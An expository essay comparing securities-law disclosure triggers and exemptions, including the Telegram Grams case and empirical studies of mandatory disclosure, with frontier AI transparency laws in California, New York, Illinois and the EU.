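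Under Regulation A, the issuer files an offering circular that describes the business, the risks and the planned use of the money, and it may not sell anything until the SEC's staff have qualified the filing. In the lower tier, for offerings up to $20 million a year, unaudited accounts are generally enough, but state officials may also review the offering. Issuers in the upper tier must file audited accounts every year but avoid state review. An ordinary buyer in that tier may spend no more than 10% of her annual income or net worth, whichever is greater, unless the shares will be listed on a national exchange. The limit applies to each offering separately, so she may put 10% into each of five companies.

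The crowdfunding rules close that gap with an annual investment limit across all crowdfunded offerings. For someone whose income or net worth is below $124,000, the limit is $2,500 or 5% of the greater of the two, whichever is more. A teacher who earns $60,000 and has $40,000 in savings can invest up to $3,000 a year. The company files a shorter form, which the staff do not approve in advance. Companies raising the least can have an executive certify their accounts, while those raising more need an accountant's review or an audit.

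These limits make sense if the problem with small offerings is that a full prospectus costs too much. The teacher does not have to be able to fend for herself, because she can lose at most $3,000. An issuer could get around a size test by splitting one large offering into several small ones, so the ceilings apply to everything it raises under the exemption over twelve months.

### Europe and Britain

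The European Union's Prospectus Regulation has similar exemptions but relies more on counting. An offer needs no prospectus if the issuer addresses it only to qualified investors, or to fewer than 150 other people in each member state. An issuer could therefore approach 149 people in each of the 27 states, or 4,023 in total, without asking whether any of them understood the offer. The American Supreme Court declined to create a numerical rule of this kind. Such a rule gives the people approached less protection, but an issuer can be sure that it has complied.

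An offer is also exempt if each unit costs at least €100,000, or if each investor must spend at least that much. The price serves as the test of who the buyers are, much as the $200,000 minimum does in the American staff letter. As a side effect, large, safe companies have a reason to sell their bonds in units that ordinary savers cannot afford.

Qualified investors in Europe are mainly banks, funds, insurers and large companies. A private person can ask an investment firm to treat her as a professional, but money alone never qualifies her. The firm must assess her knowledge, and she must normally also meet two of three conditions: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000, and at least a year in a relevant financial job. The retired teacher would probably fail, and the accountant might too if she has little money and seldom trades.

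Unlike the rule in Ralston Purina, European law lets an employer offer its shares to the whole workforce without a prospectus if it gives employees a short document about the shares and the reasons for the offer.

The EU recently loosened its size test. Member states used to choose their own limit, up to €8 million over twelve months. The Listing Act, a 2024 reform package, set a standard limit of €12 million from June 2026. A state may keep its limit at €5 million, and may require a shorter national document for offerings below the limit.

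Britain replaced the system it had inherited from the EU on 19 January 2026. Public offers of securities are now unlawful unless an exception applies. The exceptions include offers up to £5 million, offers to qualified investors and offers to fewer than 150 other people, so much of the old list survives. The main change is to larger public offers. A company joining a stock market generally still publishes a prospectus, but one that wants to raise £20 million from the public without joining a market can instead use a "public offer platform", a website whose operator the Financial Conduct Authority has authorised. The operator must investigate the company and ensure investors get the information they need, so it takes on part of the work of a prospectus. It will also want to bring further companies to the same investors, much like the underwriters and managing agencies that Akerlof's argument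 relies on.

### Keeping exempt securities away from the public

To stop private buyers from acting as underwriters, the SEC treats securities from a private placement as "restricted". Under Rule 144, an ordinary holder must generally wait six months before selling them to the public if the issuer files regular reports with the SEC, and a year if it does not. The holder bears the risk of the investment during the wait, which suggests that she bought it for herself rather than to pass it on. During that time, any holder may still sell privately to another suitable buyer. Directors and controlling shareholders face further limits on how much they can sell at a time.

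| US exemption | Who may buy | Ceiling in 12 months | Required document | Public resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | Accredited investors and up to 35 sophisticated others | None | Only for the non-accredited | After six months or a year |
| Rule 506(c) | Verified accredited investors | None | None | After six months or a year |
| Rule 144A | Large institutions | None | Basic information on request | After six months or a year |
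| Regulation A, upper tier | Anyone, with a spending limit for most | $75 million | Offering circular | Immediately |
| Crowdfunding | Anyone, with an annual spending limit for most | $5 million | Short form | After a year |

Securities can usually be resold sooner when their issuer publishes more information. Buyers can resell Regulation A shares immediately, for example, because the public already has an offering circular.

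After holding the shares for a year, however, an outside investor may sell them to anyone, even if the company has never published any information about itself. Such sales are difficult in practice because, under other rules, brokers generally cannot quote a price for shares unless current information about the company is available.

European law does not impose a holding period of this kind. The Prospectus Regulation instead treats each resale of securities from an exempt offer as a separate offer. If that offer is made to the public, it needs a prospectus or its own exemption.

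The number of shareholders also matters in the United States. A company with more than $10 million in assets must start filing regular reports once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited, even if it never made a public offering. This is close to the threshold implied by Coffee's argument about duplicated research. But the rule counts holders "of record", meaning the names on the company's register. A fund that holds shares for 300 people usually counts as one holder, and employees who received shares as pay do not count. In 2012 Congress raised the limit from 500 holders of any kind, which let large companies stay private for longer.

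### Telegram's 175 buyers

Telegram, which runs a messaging app with about 300 million monthly users, tried to combine a private sale with a token meant for everybody. In early 2018 it raised $1.7 billion from 175 funds and wealthy individuals by promising them 2.9 billion "Grams", tokens for a blockchain it had not yet built. It claimed the exemption in Rule 506(c) for the sale. These facts come from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc* (2020), a decision by Judge Kevin Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan.

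The 81 first-round buyers paid about $0.38 a Gram, and the 94 second-round buyers paid about $1.33. Telegram's pricing formula implied a price of about $3.62 when the blockchain launched. At that price, a $1 million first-round purchase would be worth about $9.5 million. First-round buyers had to hold their Grams for three to eighteen months after the launch, while second-round buyers could sell immediately.

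Telegram accepted that its contracts with the 175 buyers were securities, but said it had sold them privately to people who could look after themselves. It argued that the Grams were separate from the contracts and would be a commodity that anyone could resell, because people would be able to use them as money by the time buyers received them.

Castel rejected the division. Like the Supreme Court in the orange-grove case, he looked at the whole arrangement as it stood when the buyers paid. Telegram wanted Grams to be the first mass-market cryptocurrency, but it had sold 58% of them to 175 holders, so the plan could succeed only if those holders sold to the public. The discounts gave them a strong reason to sell, and Telegram had looked for buyers, such as venture capital firms, that would want to sell at a profit. Castel agreed that the 175 were sophisticated, but the Grams were never meant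 to "come to rest" with them. The holders were therefore underwriters, and the people who needed the Act's protection were those who would buy from them.

Telegram pointed out that every buyer had promised in writing that it was not buying to resell. Castel gave these promises little weight because they contradicted the economics of the deal. Telegram had been able to raise so much money because the buyers expected to resell. He therefore concluded that Telegram had not taken the reasonable care that Regulation D requires to ensure that buyers are not underwriters.

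The case also suggests what information the public would have missed. The 175 buyers received a technical paper, a list of risks and a warning that Telegram could spend the money on the blockchain, the messaging app or the company generally. By January 2020 Telegram had spent $405 million on the blockchain and the app, about 24% of what it had raised. Its lawyers told the court that it still reserved the right to pay any unspent money to its shareholders, the two founders. People who later bought Grams from the original buyers would not have received a registration statement telling them this.

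The SEC had gone to court on 11 October 2019, a few weeks before Telegram planned to deliver the Grams (SEC, 2019). In March 2020 Castel issued a preliminary injunction against delivery, finding it substantially likely that the SEC would win at a full trial. Telegram settled in June, before trial, agreeing to return more than $1.2 billion to the buyers and pay an $18.5 million penalty (SEC, 2020). It neither admitted nor denied liability, and said it saw limited value in fighting on (Banking Dive, 2020).

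Castel's reasoning about what an audience test is for is hard to fault, but it leaves the founders of any new currency in a difficult position. They need money before the currency exists, and professionals are the easiest people to raise it from, but a currency that stays with 175 professionals is useless. Telegram could have registered the Grams before they reached the public, at considerable cost and delay. A longer waiting period might not have saved the exemption, because the judge considered where Telegram intended the Grams to end up. MiCA's exemption requires that only qualified investors can hold the token, so a European regulator would not have to examine the issuer's intentions.

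## Does mandatory disclosure work, and what happens where it is waived?

Nobody can observe how a company would have done under different disclosure rules. Researchers therefore compare companies before and after a new rule, or compare companies the rule covers with companies it doesn't. Both comparisons can mislead, because markets change for many reasons and companies often choose whether a rule covers them.

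### New issues before and after 1933

Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) was the first well-known attempt to test whether mandatory disclosure works. He followed the prices of new industrial shares for five years, using issues above $2.5 million from 1923–28 and above $5 million from 1949–55. He divided these prices by the market average to remove the effect of general booms and slumps. In his original figures for common stock, 100 means that a share has kept pace with the market since issue. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual shares typically were from the average.

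| Years after issue | Average, 1923–28 | Average, 1949–55 | Spread, 1923–28 | Spread, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

After one year, buyers in both periods had lost almost a fifth of their money relative to the market. The later issues did better after that, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed much of this difference to the issues of 1928, a third of the early sample, which had little time to get established before the Depression. He thought the first year mattered most, because after that investors can judge a new company by its record. He doubted whether, after counting the costs of regulation, the SEC had "saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar".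 He thought registration might cost as much as 5% of the value of a new share issue, though nobody had measured the cost properly.

Stigler's tables contained errors. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied within months, in *The S.E.C. Through a Glass Darkly* (1964). According to the legal scholar Joel Seligman, they corrected the figures and found that the later issues had done better in all five years. Stigler's own recalculation put them ahead in four of the five. Some of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Seligman adds that Stigler should have allowed for how strongly each share moves with the market, and should have counted dividends. Stigler had checked dividends in a small sample, and thought including them might well favour the 1920s.

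The spread of investors' returns is probably a better guide to whether disclosure works than the average return. Suppose half of all new companies are worth $5 a share and half are worth $15, and buyers know this but cannot tell which are which. They pay $10 a share for each, so their average return is fair even though every share is mispriced by $5. If a prospectus then lets them tell the companies apart, the average return stays the same, but the pricing errors and the spread they caused disappear.

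The spread after one year fell by almost half in Stigler's figures. He found this puzzling and suggested that the SEC had mainly kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 common stock issues in 1923–27, compared with 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Young companies are harder to value, so a market with fewer of them will have a smaller spread even if nobody is better informed. Friend and Herman answered that disclosure itself could explain why young companies made a smaller share of issues, because investors are less willing to buy when they can see how risky a company is. But the cost of registering could also have put young companies off, and Stigler's figures are consistent with both explanations.

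*The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information* (Simon 1989) mainly studies the spread of abnormal returns, meaning returns after allowing for the market's movements. Simon expected the Act to matter most where investors had found information hard to get, so she took account of whether an issuer had sold shares before and whether a third party had appraised the issue. Abnormal returns were significantly less spread out after the Act. Where information had been easy to get, investors' expectations were already sound before 1933.

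This is better evidence than Stigler's that the Act made buyers better informed, and it suggests that they gained most with little-known issuers. But the comparison still spans the Depression, and the later group leaves out companies that the Act discouraged from selling shares at all. Most states also had blue sky laws by the 1920s, so a before-and-after study of 1933 can at best show what federal rules added.

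### Extending the rules to unlisted companies

Stigler wrote his article as an attack on an official study of the securities markets. One of its main recommendations was to extend regular reporting to companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (OTC), through dealers instead of on an exchange. Congress did so in 1964, the year his article appeared, for OTC companies above certain numbers of shareholders and amounts of assets. Today's shareholder-count threshold comes from that law.

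The 1964 amendments made a better experiment than the 1933 Act because companies on the New York and American exchanges had reported since the 1930s and had nothing new to do. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) uses them as a comparison group for 1,196 OTC companies, with data collected from old newspapers and other printed sources. Some of the OTC companies had previously reported nothing to the SEC and now had to register, publish audited accounts, send shareholders detailed voting documents and report insiders' trades. Between January 1963, before the bill was proposed, and November 1965, when it was clear who had complied, shares in this newly regulated group returned 11.5 to 22.1% more than those of similar listed companies. They also rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement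 that each company had begun to comply.

Greenstone and colleagues found no unusual returns over the following year, when almost no news about the law came out, so OTC shares do not seem to have been outperforming for some unrelated reason. The larger estimate depends on statistical adjustments for company size and other characteristics. Without them, the most affected companies still outperformed the listed ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The 3.5% result holds without those adjustments, and no single piece of market news can explain it, because companies announced compliance on different dates.

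A company's share price can rise without the country gaining. Suppose a chief executive quietly takes $1 million a year from his company until the new rules stop him. If he took it in cash, shareholders gain only what he loses. If he spent it on a grand office worth only $300,000 a year to him, the country gains $700,000 a year. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was of each kind. But they found that sales and income grew faster at the most affected companies than at listed ones, which suggests that managers ran the business better as well as taking less from it. Either way, the result fits Mahoney's view that disclosure works mainly by restraining insiders.

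Howell Jackson reports that his colleague Allen Ferrell, a law professor who studied the same law, also found positive abnormal returns, along with a sharp fall in the volatility of OTC shares. Jackson thinks Stigler was right to demand evidence but wrong about this reform.

These results are the strongest evidence for mandatory disclosure. But they concern regular reports by companies that already had many shareholders, and the people who gained already owned shares when the law came in. The results show much less about whether a company should need a prospectus for its first sale.

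### Companies that would rather leave

In 1999, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service for shares in small companies, also had to start filing reports with the SEC, but this time many could go elsewhere. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports research by two of the school's professors, Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz. Of the 5,613 companies subject to the new rule in January 1999, only 34% were still on the Bulletin Board in June 2001. Among those that had not been filing with the SEC, 74% left rather than start. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a quotation service without the requirement, whose list doubled to more than 6,000 securities.

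Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, conclude that the rule imposed significant costs on small companies but also benefited those that stayed. Shares in companies that started filing became easier to trade. Companies that had already been filing gained too, with higher share prices and a lasting improvement in trading, although the rule required nothing new of them. Akerlof's argument would predict this, since investors have less reason to distrust a sound company once the dubious ones have gone. Another possible explanation is that investors moved their money from the companies that left to those that remained.

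Companies' market value fell by 6 to 25% when they decided to leave, according to Greenstone and colleagues' summary of the research. This fall is consistent with two explanations of why they left. For many companies, reporting could have cost even more. The average company in Bushee and Leuz's sample was worth about $9 million, compared with about $280 million for the companies most affected in 1964, so any fixed cost of reporting would take up a far larger share of its value. But managers with something to hide would also have left, and their outside shareholders would have borne most of the loss.

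From September 2021, a later rule barred brokers from publishing quotes for OTC shares unless the issuer kept current information available to the public. In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg studied more than 3,000 securities whose issuers were not doing so when the SEC announced the rule. The issuers of about 800 began to disclose in time. The rest of the securities moved to an "Expert Market", whose quotes the public cannot see. The share of these securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from roughly 90% to under 15%.

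Shares in the 800 companies that chose to disclose rose by 19.5% more than the market in three days, and by 27% in six. The rule made access to the market depend on disclosure, so the 27% reflects the value of both together. Shares rose even when a company revealed that it had no revenue or that its losses were growing, so investors were probably pleased mainly that they would still be able to sell. Many of the 800 also presumably expected to gain more from complying than the 2,200 or so companies that did not comply.

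### How ordinary buyers fare when companies disclose less

Share prices are only an indirect guide to what happens to individual investors. *Outcomes of Investing in OTC Stocks* (White, 2016), a study by an SEC economist, used confidential records of 1.8 million trades by 212,908 people in 514 OTC stocks during 2014. The median investor lost 13.4% and held shares for 16 days. About two-thirds lost money, in a year when the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 11.4%. The chance of finding the next great company early seems a weak reason to accept these odds, since only 60 securities moved up from the main OTC service to a national exchange in 2015, and about 9,850 were quoted on the service at the end of that year.

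Losses were generally larger where companies disclosed less. The median loss was 10.9% in the service's middle tier, where companies had to keep up their reports to a regulator. In the bottom tier, it was 11.8% for companies with current information and 20% for those with limited information. It reached 60.9% in the "grey market", where nobody publishes quotes. Investors lost only 8.4% on companies that provided no information at all, but they held those shares for half as long as other bottom-tier shares and lost more per day.

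The grey-market figure is weaker evidence against poor disclosure than it looks, because White classified each stock by where it was trading when the investor sold it. If someone bought shares in a better tier and the company then collapsed and lost its quotes, the loss counts as a grey-market loss. Poor disclosure may have led to some of these losses, but in other cases the collapse would have come first. The sample also came from data that the SEC had already requested, often perhaps because it suspected fraud, so the overall losses are probably worse than those in the OTC market as a whole.

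White's study also offers some evidence on whether wealthy people can protect themselves as investors. Investors from areas with above-average house prices had a median loss of 13%, compared with 14.1% for those from other areas. The gap between better and less educated areas was similarly small. Living among rich and educated neighbours did little to protect people who bought these stocks, but comparing areas hides a lot of variation between people, so personal wealth could make more of a difference. Almost half of the investors had traded at least once in a stock while someone was promoting it, and their losses were larger. Retired people had a median loss of 14.7%, compared with 11.2% for those in work.

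### More private money, fewer public companies

A company that can raise enough money privately under an exemption for professional buyers may never need to sell shares to the public. The 1996 statute that stopped states from judging offerings of "covered securities" also removed many private placements from state registration rules, so a company could approach investors across the country without dealing with each state's rules. Private funds had previously been limited to 100 investors if they wanted to avoid regulation as mutual funds. The statute lifted that limit for funds whose investors were all wealthy enough, which for a person meant having at least $5 million in investments.

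Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2019), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, studied the consequences for start-ups. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) They used every American start-up in a large venture capital database that first raised private money between 1992 and 2016. NBER's summary of the paper, *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), reports that start-ups at least four years old raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015. Of start-ups first financed in 1994, 26% later went public, compared with 2 to 3% of those first financed in 2000 or later.

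The law clearly did not cause all of that fall. The technology share boom ended in 2000, just as the low figures begin, and the most recent start-ups had had little time to go public. Comparing states gives better evidence. Some states had coordinated their securities laws with each other before 1996, so the statute changed less for them. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found the strongest effects in the states that had not. This supports the claim that the law increased the supply of private money, but it does not show how much of the decline in IPOs the law caused.

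In a December 2018 draft, Ewens and Farre-Mensa called deregulation "a key driver" of the decline, but a year later they more cautiously called the 1996 law "one of a number of factors". In an appendix, they also discuss whether start-ups or their investors saw the law coming or lobbied for it. If so, those start-ups and investors might have changed their behaviour early, which would make the comparison between states less reliable.

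They do not think the fall in IPOs shows that public markets have failed. Founders generally like to keep control, and plentiful private money lets them insist on it. Start-ups whose founders own a larger share stay private for longer. That may suit the founders and their professional investors, who have agreed to it. But ordinary savers lose the chance to invest in some fast-growing companies, and rivals, analysts and everyone else lose the information those companies would have published. Private investors have no reason to bargain for that information for the public, which was Fox's objection to letting companies choose their own rules.

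### What happened to the private buyers

It is much harder to find out how investors do in the private offerings themselves. Private issuers report on the SEC's Form D how much they have sold, but they never have to report whether their investors got their money back. When the law waives public disclosure, it also removes the data researchers would need to judge the waiver. State regulators have long said that private offerings are among the most common subjects of their fraud cases. This is worrying, but exempt offerings raise trillions of dollars a year, so many cases could still come from a small fraction of sales.

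Crowdfunding is better documented because the offers are public. Andrea Signori and Silvio Vismara's *Does Success Bring Success?* (2018) followed 212 British companies that had raised money through Crowdcube between 2011 and 2015. Fewer than one in five had failed by the time of the study, and none of those that professional investors had backed from the start had failed. This fits Mahoney's suggestion that a knowledgeable lead investor can protect others, although the professionals may just have picked better companies. A few years is also a short time to judge a start-up, and a company can survive without paying its investors anything.

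In 2010 Congress stopped people from counting their main home towards the $1 million net worth test for accredited investors, which disqualified many more people in some states than in others. Laura Lindsey and Luke Stein, in *Angels, Entrepreneurship, and Employment Dynamics*, found that fewer new firms started in the states that lost more potential investors. A strict audience test therefore seems to reduce the number of new firms. Lindsey and Stein do not say whether the people who lost access were better off without it. If most of them would have lost their savings, protecting them might have been worth having fewer start-ups.

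### Tokens sold before the rules

During the ICO boom, no rule in practice made issuers provide disclosure. Many wrote white papers anyway, but each decided what to include, and the quality varied enormously.

In *Initial Coin Offerings* (2020), Sabrina Howell, Marina Niessner and David Yermack examined more than 1,500 token sales that together raised $12.9 billion. Issuers that disclosed more were less likely to fail later and more likely to take on staff, as were those that committed credibly to the project. In *The Role of Disclosure and Information Intermediaries in an Unregulated Capital Market* (2022), Thomas Bourveau and colleagues found that issuers with better disclosure were also more likely to raise money, and that scrutiny of their claims by outsiders, such as rating websites, played a part.

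This is roughly what the unravelling argument predicts, since good issuers had a reason to disclose. But it is poor evidence for a mandate. A founder with a working plan and an experienced team can easily write a good white paper. Requiring one from a founder who has neither would not make his project more likely to succeed. Buyers might benefit from seeing that he had little to disclose, but these studies do not measure that.

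*Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), by Shaanan Cohney, David Hoffman and colleagues, compared the white papers and contracts of the fifty ICOs that raised the most in 2017 with the software that ran their tokens, to test whether the promises were true. A token's software can enforce a promise automatically, for example by stopping the founders from selling their own tokens for two years or from creating more. Many issuers had not promised to protect buyers against self-dealing by insiders, and fewer had written such protection into the code than had promised it. A significant number had kept an undisclosed power to change the token's rules.

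Honest issuers could easily have proved these promises, because anyone able to read the published code could check them. Unravelling should have worked unusually well here, yet issuers without the protections still raised huge sums. Presumably most buyers could not read code and did not wonder why nobody had pointed them to it. The sample contains only the biggest fundraisers, so it cannot show whether better protection would have helped an issuer raise more, but it does show that issuers could succeed without it. Much of what was missing concerned founders' dealings with their own projects, which are also the subject of much of Schedule A.

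Europe's white-paper rule may provide a comparison, but it has applied only since the end of 2024, so a five-year study like Stigler's will not be possible until about 2030.

### Purpose and audience change together

The evidence for regular reporting by fairly large companies with many outside shareholders is stronger than the evidence for any particular prospectus rule. It also suggests that costs burden small companies most and that many will leave a regulated market if they can. No study compares basing the prospectus requirement on what buyers want from a product with basing it on who they are, so the evidence does not show which a legislator should choose.

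Part of the reason is that researchers study securities, which have prices and returns. Their data exclude anything that passes a purpose test as a product for use. The residents of Co-op City had no return that an economist could compare with the market's, and neither does the animator who pays for rendering time. To test the purpose line, researchers would have to measure how often such customers fail to get what they paid for, and whether a prospectus would have helped.

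The rules studied also changed several things at once. The 1964 law selected companies by size and number of shareholders, and the Bulletin Board rule applied to one trading venue. The 1996 statute widened access to professional money and removed state regulation. Lindsey and Stein come closest to isolating the effect of an audience test, but they measure start-ups and jobs rather than investors' losses.

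Even Ripple's sales would not help much, although they resemble a natural experiment because the company sold one token in two ways. Judge Torres ruled that only the institutions had bought investment contracts, so a researcher who found that one group had done better could not tell whether the reason was the buyers' purpose, their expertise or the institutions' written contracts. To separate these effects, an issuer would have to sell the same token on the same terms to professionals and to the public, promising profit to some buyers in each group and only access to the rest.

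MiCA's exemptions come closer to allowing this, because one depends on whether the service already exists and another on whether all the buyers are qualified investors. A researcher could compare losses on tokens sold under each exemption with losses on tokens that needed a white paper. But issuers choose which exemption to use, and an issuer with a weak project could launch a crude service early to avoid writing a white paper.

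## Which frontier AI releases must be accompanied by disclosure today?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make the developers of powerful AI models publish or file documents about them. Lawmakers had much the same choice of triggers for disclosure as securities regulators, and they relied mostly on size, measured by the computing power used in training. None of the laws exempts a release because the customers are professionals.

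Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. It first lets an outside laboratory test the model for dangerous abilities. A month later it sells access to forty drug companies it has vetted, and six months after that it opens the model to anyone who signs up. In California, the sale to the drug companies matters most for disclosure.

### California's compute and revenue lines

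California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

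Training on 30,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 96 days to reach that threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A model that is trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then refined with another 2 × 10^25 crosses it. But a person is a frontier developer only if they themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a small firm that adjusts somebody else's model seems to fall outside the law.

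The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large developers have to publish anything about their models' dangers. A start-up that has raised $3 billion but has annual revenue of $40 million is not large, however capable its model. Its report only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

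California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. A size exemption makes sense for a small share offering because the buyers can lose only what they put in, whereas a developer's revenue doesn't limit the harm its model could do to other people. A company that can spend $139 million on a training run can surely also afford to summarise its safety tests.

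### What counts as deployment

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

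The outside laboratory's tests are therefore not a deployment, and the developer can arrange them without publishing a report. The sale to the drug companies is a deployment, and would be even with a single customer, because SB 53 has no numerical exemption like the 35 unaccredited buyers in Rule 506(b) or the 150 people in Europe's prospectus rules. The drug companies' expertise makes no difference either.

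This is a purpose test, and the law does not settle whose purpose counts. The drug companies' access is hard to describe as mainly evaluation if they pay for it, use the model to design molecules and fill in a monthly feedback form. It is much easier to describe that way if the developer pays them to look for errors and forbids them to use the results. A court following *Howey* would look at what the developer offered and give little weight to a contract that merely labelled every customer a tester.

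SB 53 does not separately require a new report when a developer widens access to a model. Suppose a developer releases a model to forty vetted companies and opens it to everyone six months later. By then the model is not obviously new, and unless the developer has substantially modified it, the original report may be enough, even though that report could describe only the risks of use by those companies. Securities law is stricter when something sold to professionals then reaches the public, as the Telegram case showed. The developer also has some control over which modifications count as substantial, because its own published safety framework must explain how it decides.

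Using a model only within the company is not deployment, because no third party gets access, so a developer could use its most capable model for its own research for a year without publishing a transparency report. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

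### What a large developer must reveal

A large developer's transparency report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may put all this in a system card, the longer report that many companies already publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover a tendency to give bad medical advice to one patient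 at a time, or a fall in share prices, which is the loss securities law was written to address.

Separately, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and manages these risks, follow it, and review it every year. This duty does not depend on a release, and it covers models still in training. It is more like a listed company's regular reporting than a prospectus.

The transparency report is much weaker than a prospectus. The developer can publish it at the same time as it releases the model, with no waiting period or prior review by an official. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those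 the developer made reasonably and in good faith, a defense that issuers don't have under section 11 of the Securities Act.

Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the developer in the example, that is 0.05% of a year's revenue. By contrast, if a company misstates its accounts in a $200 million share offering, buyers can sue it for much of the money it raised.

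The ban on misleading statements applies whether or not a model has been deployed, just as fraud rules still apply to an exempt offering. A developer that has shown its model only to evaluators can stay silent about it, but if it announces that the model could not help anyone build a weapon, that statement must not be materially misleading.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and agreed amendments to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original act identified large developers by computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue, which brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

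The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same definition of "deploy". It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

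New York's main addition is a disclosure statement, which a large developer must have on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. This is the closest thing to registration in the three state laws, but the statement describes the company, not the model. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. Schedule A's list of large shareholders helps investors spot self-dealing, whereas New York's list mainly lets officials see who owns the developer.

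New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and private citizens cannot sue under its law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's compute, revenue and catastrophic-risk tests as matching California's, and its 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties as matching New York's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027. The duty to publish a framework begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

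From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party with expertise in the safety of frontier models, which the other two states do not. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report is similar to the certified accounts in a prospectus, and it addresses a weakness of the California law, under which nobody outside the company has to confirm that its framework operates as described. But an auditor can find that a developer followed its framework without judging whether the framework was any good.

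The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an intermediate version of the bill, widened the exception in the definition of "deploy" to include access given mainly for "researching" the model. That would cover a university group that wants to study how the model reasons, but not the drug companies, which are researching molecules rather than the model.

A company that dislikes a disclosure rule may leave the market it covers, as most of the non-filing companies on the OTC Bulletin Board did. Leaving would be expensive for frontier AI developers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state.

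### How the European Union came to use two tests

The European Union's AI Act was first designed to regulate AI systems by their purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and judging whether someone should get a loan. Under the Act, a company that supplies an AI system for one of these uses must document it, assess it and give customers instructions, although these duties are still being phased in. Safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, also count as high-risk.

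Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the regulator determines from the supplier's instructions, sales material and technical documents. American courts use a similar approach to decide whether something is an investment. A firm that sells a program for sorting photographs has not sold a high-risk system merely because a customer could use it to sort job applicants by appearance. A customer who adapts it for that purpose takes on the supplier's duties.

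General-purpose models did not fit this scheme. One model can write a poem, rank job applicants and explain a chemical reaction, and its developer may not have any particular use in mind. Counting every possible use would make every such model high-risk, while counting only advertised uses would let a developer escape the duties by advertising none. The duties would then fall on the firms that build products with the model, which usually don't know how the developer trained it. Some dangers, such as help with weapons, also come from what the model can do, whatever the developer intended.

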